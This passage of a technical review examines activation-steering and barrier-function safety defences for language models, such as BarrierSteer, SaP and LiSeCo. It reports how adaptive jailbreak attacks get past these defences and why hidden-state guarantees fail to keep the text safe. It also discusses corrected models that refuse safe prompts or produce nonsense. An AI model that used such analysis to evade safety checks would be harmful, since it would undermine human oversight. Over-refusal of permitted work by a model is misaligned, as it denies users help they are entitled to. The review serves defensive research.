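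More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the two coordinates agree in every natural state and the classifier can rely on either. The correction makes them disagree, so it can lower the classifier's score without removing the problem the score is meant to detect.

If the classifier relies mostly on h₁ instead, the same procedure changes the answer. Researchers can't distinguish the two classifiers by held-out accuracy, so they have to correct some states, let the model write, and judge the text.

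### LiSeCo's test

Cheng and Amo Alonso corrected the activations of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B at every layer from layer 8 onwards. They set narrow target ranges for the probe's score, from 0.01 ± 0.01 up to 0.99 ± 0.01, and in every case the scores of the corrected states moved into the target range. This confirms that the software works, but it doesn't test the probes, because the same probes defined the correction and scored the corrected states.

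They then scored the text with separate classifiers. As they lowered the target, all three models wrote fewer toxic or negative continuations, but the text's score did not equal the target, and even the strictest settings left some toxic and negative text. The method moved sentiment over a wider range than toxicity, even though the sentiment probes were right about 80% of the time and the toxicity probes about 90%, so probe accuracy doesn't explain the difference in range.

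The most detailed figures are for switching the output from English to Spanish. Here the probes at the controlled layers had to give English a probability of at most 0.5%. The table shows the average probability, from a separate language classifier, that the resulting text was Spanish.

| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the probes' training text | 98.7% | 91.3% | 98.8% |
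| Poems | 98.7% | 81.6% | 98.9% |
| European Parliament proceedings | 98.6% | 60.7% | 98.6% |
| Computer code | 88.9% | 28.7% | 93.1% |

LiSeCo's formula meets its constraint on any prompt, so the same guarantee about hidden states applies to all twelve numbers. The generated text mostly followed the constraint for Llama and Mistral, but mostly did not for Gemma on code.

When Gemma failed to write Spanish, it often wrote French, Portuguese or another Romance language instead. The probes had learned only from English and Spanish sentences, where "Spanish" and "not English" are equivalent, so a correction could satisfy the probe by making the state look less English without making the text Spanish. Some of the shortfall arose because Gemma often took several tokens to switch languages, and a language classifier may also struggle with code.

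Cheng and Amo Alonso also noticed that LiSeCo worked less well when the prompt already had the unwanted attribute, and they recommend it more for preventing the attribute than for correcting it once it is present. This is a concern for jailbreaks, where the harmful request is in the prompt from the start.

### Does constraining every layer close the gap?

If later layers can undo a correction, an obvious remedy is to correct those layers too. Cheng and Amo Alonso compared several choices of layers on the Spanish task:

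| Corrected layers | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 43.7% | 45.6% | 46.7% |
| Middle only | 78.3% | 45.6% | 57.4% |
| Last only | 40.0% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| All before layer 8 | 80.3% | 45.6% | 76.3% |
| Layer 8 onwards | 98.7% | 91.9% | 98.8% |
| All | 98.7% | 96.4% | 97.5% |

Half the prompts in the language test set were already in Spanish, so a score near 45% probably means the correction did almost nothing.

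Correcting many layers clearly works better than correcting one, but the result for the last layer alone suggests that later layers reversing the correction isn't the main problem. Only a normalisation and the unembedding follow the last layer, so no later layer could reverse the correction there. The probe's constraint held at that layer, yet the text still didn't become Spanish. The most likely explanation is that the probe's direction there predicts the language of a text but has little influence on which token the model picks.

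Correcting more layers may help because the model receives more corrections in total, which has nothing to do with the guarantee. Correcting all layers, rather than layer 8 onwards, improved only Gemma's score, and it roughly doubled the perplexity of the text for Llama and more than tripled it for Mistral.

Constraining more layers also does not correct an error that all the probes share. The probes at every layer were trained on the same sentences, none of which were in Portuguese. Constraining every layer shortens the distance over which the model can undo a correction, but it still assumes that each layer's probe is accurate on corrected states.

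### What adaptive attacks reveal

BarrierSteer stopped every fixed attack on Gemma-2-9B, but 53% of adaptive attacks succeeded, compared with 70% on the undefended model. The theorem applies equally to both kinds of attack because it doesn't depend on the prompt. A perfect score on fixed attacks therefore doesn't show that satisfying the constraint keeps the text safe.

Adaptive attacks still succeeded often when the correction was stronger. The 53% success rate matches Tran and colleagues' results for α = 0.1, although they give 0.01 as the setting for their main comparison. The adaptive rate was 73% at α = 0.01, no better than with no defence, and 67% at α = 1. Fixed attacks had a 0% success rate at all three settings.

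At least three failures could produce these numbers. The classifier may have labelled the harmful states safe, so the software never corrected them. This is quite plausible, because Tran and colleagues kept adaptive attacks out of the training data, and the classifier may have met unfamiliar natural states. The correction may also have been too short to matter, but this seems less likely because raising α a hundredfold helped so little. Or the classifier may have labelled the corrected states safe while the model went on to write harmful text. Only this third failure involves corrected states that the classifier wrongly labels safe.

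The 53% also has a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across five runs, so the result depends heavily on which barrier the training produces. Gemma is the worst case of the four models. The success rate of adaptive attacks fell from 72% to 1.6% on Llama-2-7B, from 74% to 19.6% on Ministral-8B and from 62% to 24.8% on Qwen2-1.5B. Recording the barrier's value before and after each correction during the successful attacks would show which failure causes most of them.

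### A proof about the first token

Other guarantees apply to different objects. In *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025) control only the first token of the input. They treat depth as continuous time, so the tokens' vectors move smoothly over an ellipsoid instead of jumping from layer to layer. A controller can push the first token's vector at any depth, with no limit on the size of the push. The aim is to keep a toxicity score, computed from the last token, below a threshold.

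A push on the first token doesn't move the last one immediately. It moves the first token, which changes what attention passes to the last token, which changes the last token's velocity. A driver faces a similar delay, because the accelerator changes the car's speed and only then its position. The controller therefore has to act before the score reaches the threshold. Write h for the threshold minus the toxicity score. Silvestre and colleagues require h to stay non-negative, and also

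h₁ = (rate of change of h) + α(h),

where α is now an increasing function.

The proof relies on a matrix that describes how the first token's position affects the last token's velocity. If the matrix is invertible, the controller can accelerate the last token in any direction. It is invertible for almost every choice of attention weights, by the same kind of argument that Mishra and colleagues used for unreachable states. Silvestre and colleagues conclude that the controller can keep the score below the threshold if the system starts in the safe set, provided that the score is smooth and its slope is non-zero at the boundary and beyond it.

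A guarantee that holds for almost every set of weights at any given state may still fail at some states for a particular model. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* that the exceptional weights may be different for each state. Similarly, for any one number x, almost every number w differs from x, but no w differs from every x. Singh and colleagues therefore require engineers to check the matrix for the actual model over the whole region in which it operates.

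An invertible matrix may also give very weak control. To show that the determinant isn't always zero, the proof uses a case in which every head attends equally to all tokens. In that case, with 32 heads, 1,000 tokens and 4,096 coordinates, the last token's acceleration would be only 0.0005 times the first token's velocity. A trained model may attend to the first token much more, but the theorem sets no limit on how large a control input might be needed. Silvestre and colleagues leave the design of a controller to others and report no experiments.

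Singh and colleagues extend the result by adding a safety margin ε. They use a function that grows without limit as h falls towards ε, such as

V(h) = ln(h / (h − ε)).

With ε = 0.1, V rises from 0.7 at h = 0.2 to 4.6 at h = 0.101. Limiting the growth of V therefore keeps h above the margin, and the paper proves that h never falls below the lower of its starting value and a chosen target. The paper states that its guarantees apply to the mathematical model and its toxicity score, not to the behaviour of a deployed language model, which has separate layers, rounded numbers and random sampling.

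They also show that a margin can compensate for error in an approximate classifier. Their method needs a smooth classifier, so it may have to use a smooth stand-in for the real one. If the two never differ by more than η, enforcing a margin of ε on the stand-in leaves a margin of at least ε − η on the real classifier. For example, a margin of 0.2 with an error of at most 0.05 leaves at least 0.15. The same arithmetic would extend a guarantee from a hidden state to the text if anyone could bound the classifier's worst error on corrected states. Its average accuracy on natural states doesn't provide that bound.

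### Guarantees over conversations and words

*Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025) applies barriers to whole conversations. Some attackers spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking questions, so that each answer seems acceptable alone. Hu and colleagues convert every question and answer into a vector with a separate embedding model. They train one network to update a "dialogue state" after each turn and another to predict, from that state and the next question, whether the answer will be unsafe.

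Their barrier is the predictor's worst score over every question that could reasonably come next. They prove that the conversation stays safe if, at each turn, this score is on the safe side and will remain there after the next turn, whatever the user asks. The proof assumes that the learned networks describe the conversation correctly. It also requires the worst of all reasonable questions, which nobody can compute. In practice, they assume that the worst questions are those from known attack methods, so the guarantee doesn't cover a new attack that asks something worse.

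The defence blocks a question when the predictor's score is too high. It can only refuse, but because it doesn't edit hidden states, it creates no off-distribution states and no later layer can undo it.

Miyaoka and Inoue's *CBF-LLM* (2024) acts on the generated text. According to Silvestre and colleagues, the method filters the next-token probabilities, if necessary, after the model has computed them. Hu and colleagues say it targets jailbreaks within a single turn.

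One way to get a text-level guarantee is to use a filter that allows only tokens after which a text classifier still scores the whole text as safe. If the text starts safe, it stays safe by that classifier for as long as at least one token is allowed. This is forward invariance that holds exactly at each step, without assumptions about smooth motion, later layers or sampling. The filter can reach a point where no token is allowed, and the classifier can be wrong. But the classifier scores the text itself, and an ordinary prompt could have produced every resulting hidden state.

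## How much fluency and capability do the corrections cost?

On Ministral-8B, SaP cut the average success rate of attacks from 55.8% to 3.3%, and the model's MMLU score hardly changed (63.4% before, 63.3% after). But Chen and colleagues single out the same model for incoherent output under attack.

These findings are compatible, because MMLU contains no attacks and the judge scores nonsense answers to attacks as harmless. A rate of 3.3% could therefore come from a model that refuses nearly every attack or one that breaks down under nearly every attack. Neither Chen et al. nor Tran et al. report how many of the harmless answers were refusals and how many were broken text.

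A low rate of harmful answers doesn't imply a high rate of refusal, because most answers can be neither harmful nor refusals. When Skifstad and colleagues steered only the last position of Gemma-2-9B to stop it refusing, 86% of its answers were neither. Their aim was the opposite of a safety correction, and some of those answers may have been readable.

Nonsense blocks a malicious request about as well as a refusal does. It is worse than a refusal for people whose harmless requests the classifier flags by mistake, because after a refusal they can at least see what happened and rephrase the question. Nonsense would also weaken the case for using the classifier's direction, because if a correction works by breaking the model, a random push of the same size might work equally well.

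Ministral-8B stays coherent in ordinary conversation when SaP is applied. Chen and colleagues tested this on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that a language model scores out of ten. Ministral-8B scored 7.3 without SaP and 8.3 with it, Llama-2-7B rose from 6.0 to 6.6, and Qwen2-1.5B fell from 6.0 to 5.5. There is no obvious reason SaP would improve conversation, so Ministral-8B's one-point rise mostly reflects noise in the scores, but 8.3 is still too high for a model that writes nonsense. The incoherence seems to be concentrated in answers to attacks, where the state can start deep in the unsafe region and SaP may have to correct token after token.

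### BarrierSteer at different strengths

Tran and colleagues ran BarrierSteer with four merged barriers and κ = 100 at seven values of its strength setting α, from 0.001 to 1. The table gives results for four of those values. The figures after ± are standard deviations across runs.

| Model | α | Safe prompts refused (XSTest) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | No correction | 20.4% | 64.7% | 64.2% |
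| | 0.01 | 15.5 ± 6.9 | 64.5 ± 0.1 | 53.0 ± 14.0 |
| | 0.1 | 21.0 ± 7.0 | 63.1 ± 2.0 | 62.6 ± 2.5 |
| | 0.2 | 68.3 ± 23.8 | 55.8 ± 11.4 | 10.3 ± 14.5 |
| | 1 | 57.9 ± 33.1 | 43.9 ± 13.8 | 5.8 ± 8.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | No correction | 27.6% | 55.7% | 24.9% |
| | 0.01 | 29.4 ± 1.5 | 55.7 ± 0.1 | 13.0 ± 0.6 |
| | 0.1 | 60.1 ± 21.7 | 50.2 ± 4.6 | 12.4 ± 1.7 |
| | 0.2 | 66.5 ± 14.3 | 45.9 ± 7.0 | 11.4 ± 1.9 |
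| | 1 | 76.9 ± 4.6 | 37.8 ± 2.8 | 7.3 ± 0.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | No correction | 28.0% | 71.9% | 74.2% |
| | 0.01 | 35.0 ± 0.7 | 71.8 ± 0.0 | 73.8 ± 0.1 |
| | 0.1 | 32.0 ± 0.4 | 71.9 ± 0.1 | 73.7 ± 0.0 |
| | 0.2 | 33.8 ± 0.2 | 71.3 ± 0.6 | 73.5 ± 0.0 |
| | 1 | 34.2 ± 1.5 | 65.3 ± 6.6 | 67.2 ± 6.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | No correction | 41.6% | 46.5% | 20.9% |
| | 0.01 | 43.6 ± 0.8 | 46.5 ± 0.0 | 21.4 ± 0.6 |
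| | 0.1 | 43.4 ± 0.8 | 46.6 ± 0.0 | 20.9 ± 0.6 |
| | 0.2 | 44.8 ± 2.4 | 46.1 ± 0.7 | 18.0 ± 4.8 |
| | 1 | 49.1 ± 1.3 | 44.4 ± 2.9 | 16.5 ± 4.1 |

On Ministral-8B, doubling α from 0.1 to 0.2 cut GSM8K accuracy from 62.6% to 10.3% and raised over-refusal from 21% to 68%. The success rate of fixed attacks was already only 0.8%, and it fell to 0.3%. Gemma-2-9B and Llama-2-7B lost much less, even at α = 1. Gemma lost about seven points on both MMLU and GSM8K. Llama lost two points on MMLU and four on GSM8K, though those four points were about a fifth of the problems it could solve before the correction.

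The standard deviations for Ministral are so large that the averages don't represent a typical run. The α = 0.1 and α = 0.2 settings also seem to involve different numbers of runs. XSTest has 250 prompts, so each run's score is a multiple of 0.4. The unrounded average is 20.96 at α = 0.1, which is possible with five runs but not three, and 68.27 at α = 0.2, which is possible with three runs but not five. If the GSM8K figure of 10.3 ± 14.5 also comes from three runs, then one of them scored about 27% and the other two scored under 4%.

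The dip at α = 0.01 has a similar explanation. The XSTest average there is also consistent with three runs. For three GSM8K scores to average 53.0 with a standard deviation of 14.0, one must be near 37%, unless another run scored several points above the uncorrected model. One set of barriers apparently did serious damage at a setting ten times weaker than the one that looks safe on average. The barriers that training happens to produce may matter about as much as α.

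Tran and colleagues state that their main comparison uses α = 0.01, but their results for Gemma, Ministral-8B and Llama-2-7B exactly match those for α = 0.1, including the standard deviations. Only the Qwen2-1.5B results match α = 0.01. This could be a labelling mistake, but it affects how the results look, because no single α in the sweep gives all four results. With α = 0.01 everywhere, fixed attacks on Ministral would have succeeded 8.6% of the time, not 0.8%. With α = 0.1 everywhere, Qwen2 would have refused 60% of safe prompts, not 29%. Choosing α separately for each model is reasonable as long as someone tests each model first, since doubling Ministral's α would make the model collapse.

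### Damage that buys no safety

The constant κ, which controls how the barriers merge, can do as much damage as α. Tran and colleagues varied it on Gemma-2-9B with α fixed at 0.2:

| κ | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.8 ± 9.1 | 44.3 ± 10.0 | 54.7 ± 4.6 |
| 10 | 37.9 ± 7.3 | 68.8 ± 2.0 | 70.0 ± 5.4 |
| 25 | 40.0 ± 10.8 | 70.5 ± 1.3 | 68.2 ± 10.2 |
| 50 | 41.2 ± 11.8 | 70.4 ± 1.2 | 67.9 ± 10.1 |
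| 100 | 38.5 ± 8.2 | 71.0 ± 0.6 | 67.4 ± 10.5 |

No fixed attack succeeded at any value of κ, and the success rate of adaptive attacks stayed between 54% and 58%. Lowering κ from 100 to 1 reduced the MMLU score by 27 points without any measurable gain in safety. One likely reason for the drop is the merging offset, which can reach 1.4 with four barriers at κ = 1 and requires a larger correction than the barriers themselves do. The success rate of fixed attacks was already zero, so it couldn't be used to detect that the corrections had become longer than necessary.

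Over-refusal was no higher at κ = 1 than at κ = 100, so a general tendency to refuse probably did not cause the collapse in Gemma's MMLU score.

Qwen2-1.5B shows a similar contrast. At α = 1, the default version of BarrierSteer, which merges the barriers, and the version that keeps only the two most violated barriers both stopped every fixed attack, and both refused about three quarters of the safe prompts (77% and 74%). But MMLU fell from 55.7% without correction to 37.8% with the default version and only to 54.3% with the two-barrier version. A correction can evidently cause heavy over-refusal with little loss of knowledge. GSM8K was low in both versions, at 7.3% and 8.0%. The two-barrier version may correct fewer states, because its published formula, read literally, makes no correction when only one barrier is violated.

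Repeating an experiment can also change the result. The κ sweep and the α sweep both include Gemma-2-9B with α = 0.2 and κ = 100, but the GSM8K score was 67.4 ± 10.5 in one and 73.5 ± 0.04 in the other. A standard deviation of 0.04 from a handful of runs therefore does not reliably indicate what the score would be with another set of barriers.

The researchers measured only harmfulness in the test with 14 categories of harm, where a utility score is most needed. The test used α = 1 and κ = 0.01 on Qwen2-1.5B. On the same model, α = 1 had already cut MMLU to 37.8% at κ = 100, and κ = 0.01 is one hundredth of the value that did the damage on Gemma.

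Before merging the 14 barriers, Tran and colleagues tested each one alone. A barrier trained only on copyright violations cut harmful answers across all 14 categories from 22.8% to 5.7%, and one trained only on cyberattacks cut them to 3.1%. They interpret this as evidence that a barrier for one risk also protects against others. They may be right, since different kinds of harmful requests could share features at layer 20. But a correction that made the model refuse nearly everything, or write nonsense, would also reduce harmful answers. Testing the copyright barrier on harmless questions would help distinguish these explanations.

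### Few corrections, or harmless ones?

Some benchmark scores seem to have held steady because the software hardly ever intervened. When Tran and colleagues reran SaP on Gemma-2-9B, the model scored 38.38% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, both with and without SaP, and the score didn't vary between runs. If the separately trained polytopes had altered many answers, the score would probably have changed at least slightly.

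On Ministral-8B, however, SaP's classifier must have flagged a large share of the MMLU questions. Chen and colleagues also tested a defence that uses the same kind of polytope but, instead of steering, replaces each token the polytope labels unsafe with "Sorry". This cut Ministral's MMLU score from 63.4% to 28.5%. Only flagged questions can be affected, so the polytope flagged at least 35% of them. If it flagged easy and hard questions equally often and every flagged answer counted as wrong, the share was 55%.

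Steering on those questions left the score at 63.3%. Many corrections on harmless questions therefore left the answers intact, which is some of the best evidence that a model can tolerate these edits. On Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-1.5B, replacing flagged tokens lowered the score by only 1.2 and 1.5 points. By the same reasoning, the polytopes for these models flagged about 3% of questions, so we can learn almost nothing about tolerance from their steady scores under steering.

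The Ministral result has two limitations. MMLU requires only the letter of the right option, so a correction has very little text to disrupt. The corrections may also have been small, because Chen and colleagues weighted violations at 0.25 in Ministral's steering objective, compared with 4 for Llama and 10 for Qwen2. They can't all have been negligible, though, since the same settings produced incoherent text under attack.

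BarrierSteer's α sweep allows a similar calculation. At α = 1, Qwen2's MMLU score fell by 18 points, so the barriers must have flagged at least 18% of the questions. If the corrected answers were no better than guesses among four options, the barriers flagged about 58%. For Ministral, the minimum is 21%. Whether a barrier is negative at a given point in a given text doesn't depend on α, so the barriers would have flagged the same questions at α = 0.01, where the score stayed level because the corrections were weak.

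Longer answers are a harder test, but BarrierSteer barely lowered Gemma-2-9B's scores on them. The model's MT-Bench score fell from 7.19 to 7.15, and its score on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a length limit, fell from 65.8% to 64.9%. Directional ablation, which edits every token whether or not a classifier flags it, cut the scores to 4.96 and 33.1%, so BarrierSteer preserves Gemma's ordinary behaviour far better. Tran and colleagues don't report how often BarrierSteer intervened, so we can't tell whether it does this by leaving most tokens alone or by making harmless changes.

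At α = 0.2, Ministral kept most of its MMLU score but only about a sixth of its GSM8K score, which fits the idea that damage accumulates over a long answer. If each token of a 100-token solution had a 1.8% chance of going irreparably wrong, only 16% of solutions would avoid such an error, while a one-letter answer would rarely be affected. Refusals are another possible explanation, because over-refusal rose at the same setting and a refused mathematics problem counts as a wrong answer. Accumulating damage doesn't fit the result at κ = 1 for Gemma, which lost more on MMLU than on GSM8K.

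### The halved mathematics score

Qwen2-1.5B solves 24.9% of GSM8K problems without correction. Under four methods that change its hidden states, Tran and colleagues report almost the same, much lower score:

| Method | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 24.9% | 55.7% |
| Activation addition | 12.4% | 55.7% |
| Directional ablation | 13.1% | 54.8% |
| SaP | 12.6% | 55.7% |
| BarrierSteer | 13.0% | 55.7% |
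| ReFT-r1 | 22.9% | 55.6% |

The four methods push in different directions, by different amounts and on different tokens, so they are unlikely to all do the same damage. The score also barely changes with correction strength. BarrierSteer scores 13.0% at α = 0.001, 13.0% at 0.01 and 12.4% at 0.1, although over-refusal doubles over that range. A problem with how the researchers ran the evaluation is the more likely cause. For example, the steering software might format the prompt differently, stop answers too early or mishandle the stored keys and values.

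ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction for its edit, also changes the state at layer 20 but keeps most of the score. This rules out the simplest version of the explanation, that any edit at this layer halves the score. The explanation could still hold if ReFT-r1 ran through different code. The score is certainly sensitive to the prompt, since adding a few sentences that remind Qwen2 to behave responsibly raised it to 31.0%.

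A tiny α isn't a perfect check, because BarrierSteer can make a sizeable correction at any α when an answer suddenly becomes less safe. Running the same software with every correction set to zero would show whether the corrections caused the halving. If the score stayed near 13%, the halving would be an artefact of the software, and the corrections would account only for the further fall to 7.3% at α = 1. If it returned to 25%, four unrelated edits would have halved a small model's ability at arithmetic without affecting its general knowledge.

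### How strength and frequency affect fluency

Research on ordinary steering shows more clearly how much fluency and capability are lost, because the researchers choose the steering strength. Xu and colleagues measured the loss with pairs of well-written, on-topic answers to the same prompt, such as a positive and a negative review of a restaurant. The ratio of the two answers' probabilities indicates which opinion the model is more likely to express. The sum measures what Xu and colleagues call utility, because it falls when probability shifts to other outputs, such as off-topic or incoherent text.

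Utility was highest with almost no steering and fell as the steering got stronger in either direction. Xu and colleagues describe this with a "validity" factor that shrinks as the steered state moves away from the activation manifold:

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

log-odds of utility = β D(m) + c.

Here m is the steering strength, and m₀ is the strength at which the steered state comes closest to the manifold. L sets how far the state can go before validity drops, and p sets how steeply it drops. The constants β and c fix the height of the curve.

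With illustrative values of m₀ = 0, L = 4, p = 1, β = 6 and c = −2, the unsteered model has D = 1, log-odds of 4 and a utility of 98%. Utility falls to 94% at a strength of 1, 73% at 2 and 31% at 4. The first unit of strength lowers utility by four percentage points and the second by 21, so a setting can show little loss in tests and still be close to a steep decline. Ministral's drop between α = 0.1 and 0.2 has this general shape.

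The model also explains why increasing the steering strength has a limited effect. The intended effect grows in proportion to m at first, but the same kind of validity factor multiplies it. Once the state is far from the manifold, steering more strongly does more damage and may even weaken the effect on the language model's preference.

Xu and colleagues' utility curves usually accounted for more than 97% of the variation (R² above 0.97) on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. This fit is less impressive than it sounds because each curve has eight adjustable numbers, including separate values of m₀, L and p for positive and negative steering, and could follow most smooth humps. They acknowledge that they left safety-critical content and steering strengths that vary during use largely unexplored, and minimal-norm corrections involve both.

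Fluency depends on how many tokens are steered as well as how strongly each one is steered. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-2-2B away from toxic text by adding a fixed vector at randomly chosen tokens. Perplexity, computed with the older model GPT-2, rose steadily as the share of steered tokens increased to 100%. So did repetition, measured as the share of three-token and four-token sequences that recur in a text.

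Much of that damage was unnecessary. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering a random half of the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity. Steering towards an emotion required more tokens, and steering 70% of all tokens gave over 75% of the full effect.

Eshraghi and colleagues steered Llama or Gemma to sound afraid, and an emotion classifier gave one of the sample texts a 98% probability of expressing fear, even though it includes the sentence "But I don still coming back into the forest every day." A classifier that measures only fear doesn't penalize broken language, and neither does a judge that measures only harm.

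Eshraghi and colleagues also added three safeguards: they restored the hidden state's original length after each correction, capped the strength of the features they were boosting, and penalised repeated tokens when the model chose its next word. With all three on, perplexity fell sharply and the text became less repetitive. This is consistent with abnormal states having caused the problems, but doesn't establish it, because the repetition penalty acts on the output probabilities and would reduce repetition even if every hidden state were as abnormal as before. Testing the safeguards one at a time would show how much the changes to the hidden state contributed.

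A method such as BarrierSteer applies little total correction to an answer that it flags once and much more to one that it flags at every token. This would explain why SaP can leave conversation fluent but still produce nonsense under attack. It also means that benchmark scores on harmless prompts underestimate the damage to the answers that are corrected most.

### Telling the causes apart

A model's score can drop after correction for reasons other than an off-distribution state. The model may have refused a harmless question, or the correction may have been much larger than the constraint required. The correction may also have changed something besides safety, such as the topic, while staying well within the normal range. Or the researchers' software may have a bug. Each explanation predicts a different result in a suitable control experiment.

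| Possible cause | Control experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the evaluation | Run the steering software with every correction set to zero | The score still falls |
| Over-refusal | Label refusals, then score only the questions the model tried to answer | The remaining answers are as good as before |
| Excess strength | Stop each correction at the classifier's boundary | The score recovers and attacks still fail |
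| Wrong direction | Satisfy the same constraint with a correction that follows natural variation | The score stays low although the state is normal |
| Off-distribution state | Use the same pair of corrections, one normal and one abnormal | Only the abnormal one damages the text |

Comparing a normal correction with an abnormal one is the most informative of these experiments and the hardest to do well. The two corrections should raise the classifier's output equally and change the model's refusal rate by about the same amount. Otherwise, the abnormal one might do more damage only because it is stronger. The result also depends on how the researchers measure abnormality, and Liu and Chen's planted pathways show that common measures of distance can rank edits in the wrong order.

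A useful control would be to push the activations the same distance as each correction, but in a random direction. If this stopped attacks equally well and damaged fluency equally, the safety classifier's direction would add nothing beyond disruption. If it did neither, the direction would matter, and the damage would be specific to the correction.

For all of these experiments, researchers would need to record how often the software intervened on each benchmark and how far it moved the state. They could then score the answers with interventions separately. An overall MMLU score of 63% might include a score of 40% on the questions where the software intervened, and the published averages can't rule this out for most of the models.

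The paired answers that Xu and colleagues use would also work for harmful requests. For each request, researchers could write one harmful answer and one fluent refusal, then measure the probability of each before and after the correction. If the correction works as intended, probability moves from the harmful answer to the refusal and their sum stays about the same, but if it breaks the model, the sum falls sharply. The test would therefore detect damage that a judge of harmfulness counts as success. Researchers would need several refusals per request, because the sum could also fall if the correction leads to a different, equally good refusal.

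## Can a correction meet the constraint and stay within the normal range?

A minimal-norm correction has to meet only the safety constraint. To keep the result normal as well, the software needs a second condition:

minimise ‖h′ − h‖ subject to b(h′) ≥ 0 and p(h′) ≥ p_min,

where p(h′) is the density of natural states at h′, and p_min is a cut-off that the researchers choose.

This combined problem can be solved exactly in the earlier two-coordinate example, where natural states have standard deviations of 10 and 1, the state starts at (0, 0), and its safety score must reach 4. The shortest correction had length 4 and ended 3.2 standard deviations from the mean. If the corrected state must also lie within 2 standard deviations of the mean, the shortest correction ends at (4.06, 1.96) and has length 4.5, so a correction 0.5 longer reduces the departure from 3.2 to 2 standard deviations. With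 a limit of 1 standard deviation, the shortest correction ends at (5.56, 0.83) and has length 5.6. With a limit below 0.66, no state meets both conditions.

Handling the two conditions in turn can fail. Suppose the software makes the shortest correction, then pulls the state straight back towards the mean until it is within 2 standard deviations. The score at the end point, (1.50, 1.99), is only 2.5, so the state is unsafe again. The software could keep alternating between the two regions, moving to the nearest point of each in turn. This converges on a state in both regions if they are convex and overlap. A thin, curved region isn't convex, so in a language model the alternation may never reach a state that meets both conditions.

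The corrected state must also fit the context, which makes the problem harder. A hidden state from a bread recipe is natural and safe, but it would make little sense halfway through a program for breaking into a network, so the density p should depend on the text so far. Conditioning on the exact text would be too strict, because a given text produces only one hidden state at each layer and position, and that is the state the classifier flagged. In practice, "plausible in context" has to mean close to the states that similar texts produce, such as the same request followed by a refusal. These refusal states may be close to the flagged state at the first token of an answer but far from it after ten lines of working code, because few natural texts contain a refusal at that point.

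### Moving a group of activations together

*Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for correcting the outputs of attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention step. The method uses a linear classifier for each head, trained to detect undesirable text. If enough of the classifiers in a layer flag the text, the method edits the heads whose classifiers flagged it.

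The edit is a linear map, a ↦ Ga + g, which the researchers compute in advance for each head. They treat the head's flagged activations as a Gaussian cloud and look for the least change to its mean and covariance that puts nearly all of the cloud on the desirable side. If negative scores are desirable, the condition is

mean score + Γ × (standard deviation of the scores) ≤ 0.

If the activations were Gaussian, Γ = 1.64 would put 95% of the edited activations on the desirable side. Nguyen and colleagues tune Γ directly and mostly use 15, which would correspond to a failure rate of about 4 in 10⁵¹. At that setting, Γ controls the strength of the edit and no longer corresponds to a meaningful probability.

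This method minimises the change from the undesirable activations, not the distance to natural desirable ones. Another constraint keeps the edited activations at least about as spread out as the desirable ones, but nothing keeps the centres of the two groups close together. At Γ = 15, the centre of the edited activations lies 15 standard deviations past the boundary. Natural desirable activations are probably nowhere near that far past it, since the head classifiers at the default setting flag 78% of desirable texts on average. The condition meant to make the edit reliable may therefore push activations out of the normal range.

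The effect of Γ on Llama-7B's TruthfulQA answers is consistent with this concern. The last column measures how much the edit changes the next-token probabilities (KL divergence).

| Γ | Truthful answers | Informative answers | Change in next-token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 95.5% | 0 |
| 5 | 28.4% | 92.0% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 36.1% | 91.5% | 0.04 |
| 15 | 44.5% | 90.8% | 0.07 |
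| 20 | 43.5% | 84.2% | 0.18 |

Between 15 and 20, truthfulness stops improving, informativeness drops, and Nguyen and colleagues see more unnatural sentences.

Nguyen and colleagues' closest experiment to a safety test measured toxicity in GPT-2 Large. Their method reduced the share of toxic outputs from 25% to 9%, while perplexity rose from 24.7 to 27.1. MIMIC, an older method that matches the mean and covariance of the desirable activations, also reached 9%, but with a perplexity of 30.7, so matching those two statistics evidently doesn't guarantee fluent text. Nguyen and colleagues' method meets the Gaussian condition by construction, but they don't report how many real activations ended on the desirable side. Each head's map takes about 50 seconds to compute, and the edits make answers 3% to 5% slower.

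### A step length based on known states

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) limits how far a correction can go in models that accept images and video. Its method, MARS, moves hidden states along a refusal direction, which is the average state from refused text prompts minus the average from accepted ones. It acts only if the state already points partly in that direction. The step length is the distance from the state to the nearer of the two averages. D'Incà and colleagues call the sphere of that radius a trust region and reason that the model's known states cover the space inside it.

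This reasoning is weak in high dimensions. The nearer average lies in one direction, and a step of the same length in another direction may reach a region with no normal states. If states varied equally in all 4,096 directions, a typical one would be about 64 standard deviations from its average, as before, and MARS would move it that far along the refusal direction alone. Real states vary mostly in far fewer directions, so the step would be less extreme. But the radius still combines the variation in every direction, and MARS moves the state that full distance in one. The formula also always moves the state to the edge of the sphere, so the radius sets the length of the step instead of capping it.

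MARS improved safety. With it, Qwen3-VL refused to describe 78.5% of unsafe images, up from 14.2%, and refused only 2.2% of safe ones. Accuracy on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, stayed the same on four of five models but fell from 50.8% to 38.2% on Qwen3.5. D'Incà and colleagues mention modest over-refusal on that model, but it refused only 0.6% of safe images in the image-description test, so damaged states are also a possible cause. MARS has no safety constraint to recheck after the step, because it is designed to increase refusals rather than reach a particular classifier score.

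The study also shows how much the normal range depends on the input. Before any adjustment, both safe and unsafe images produced states that pointed towards refusal. D'Incà and colleagues fixed this by subtracting the average state for plain, randomly coloured images. Without that step, steering made Molmo2 refuse 99.2% of safe images.

### Leaving benign inputs alone

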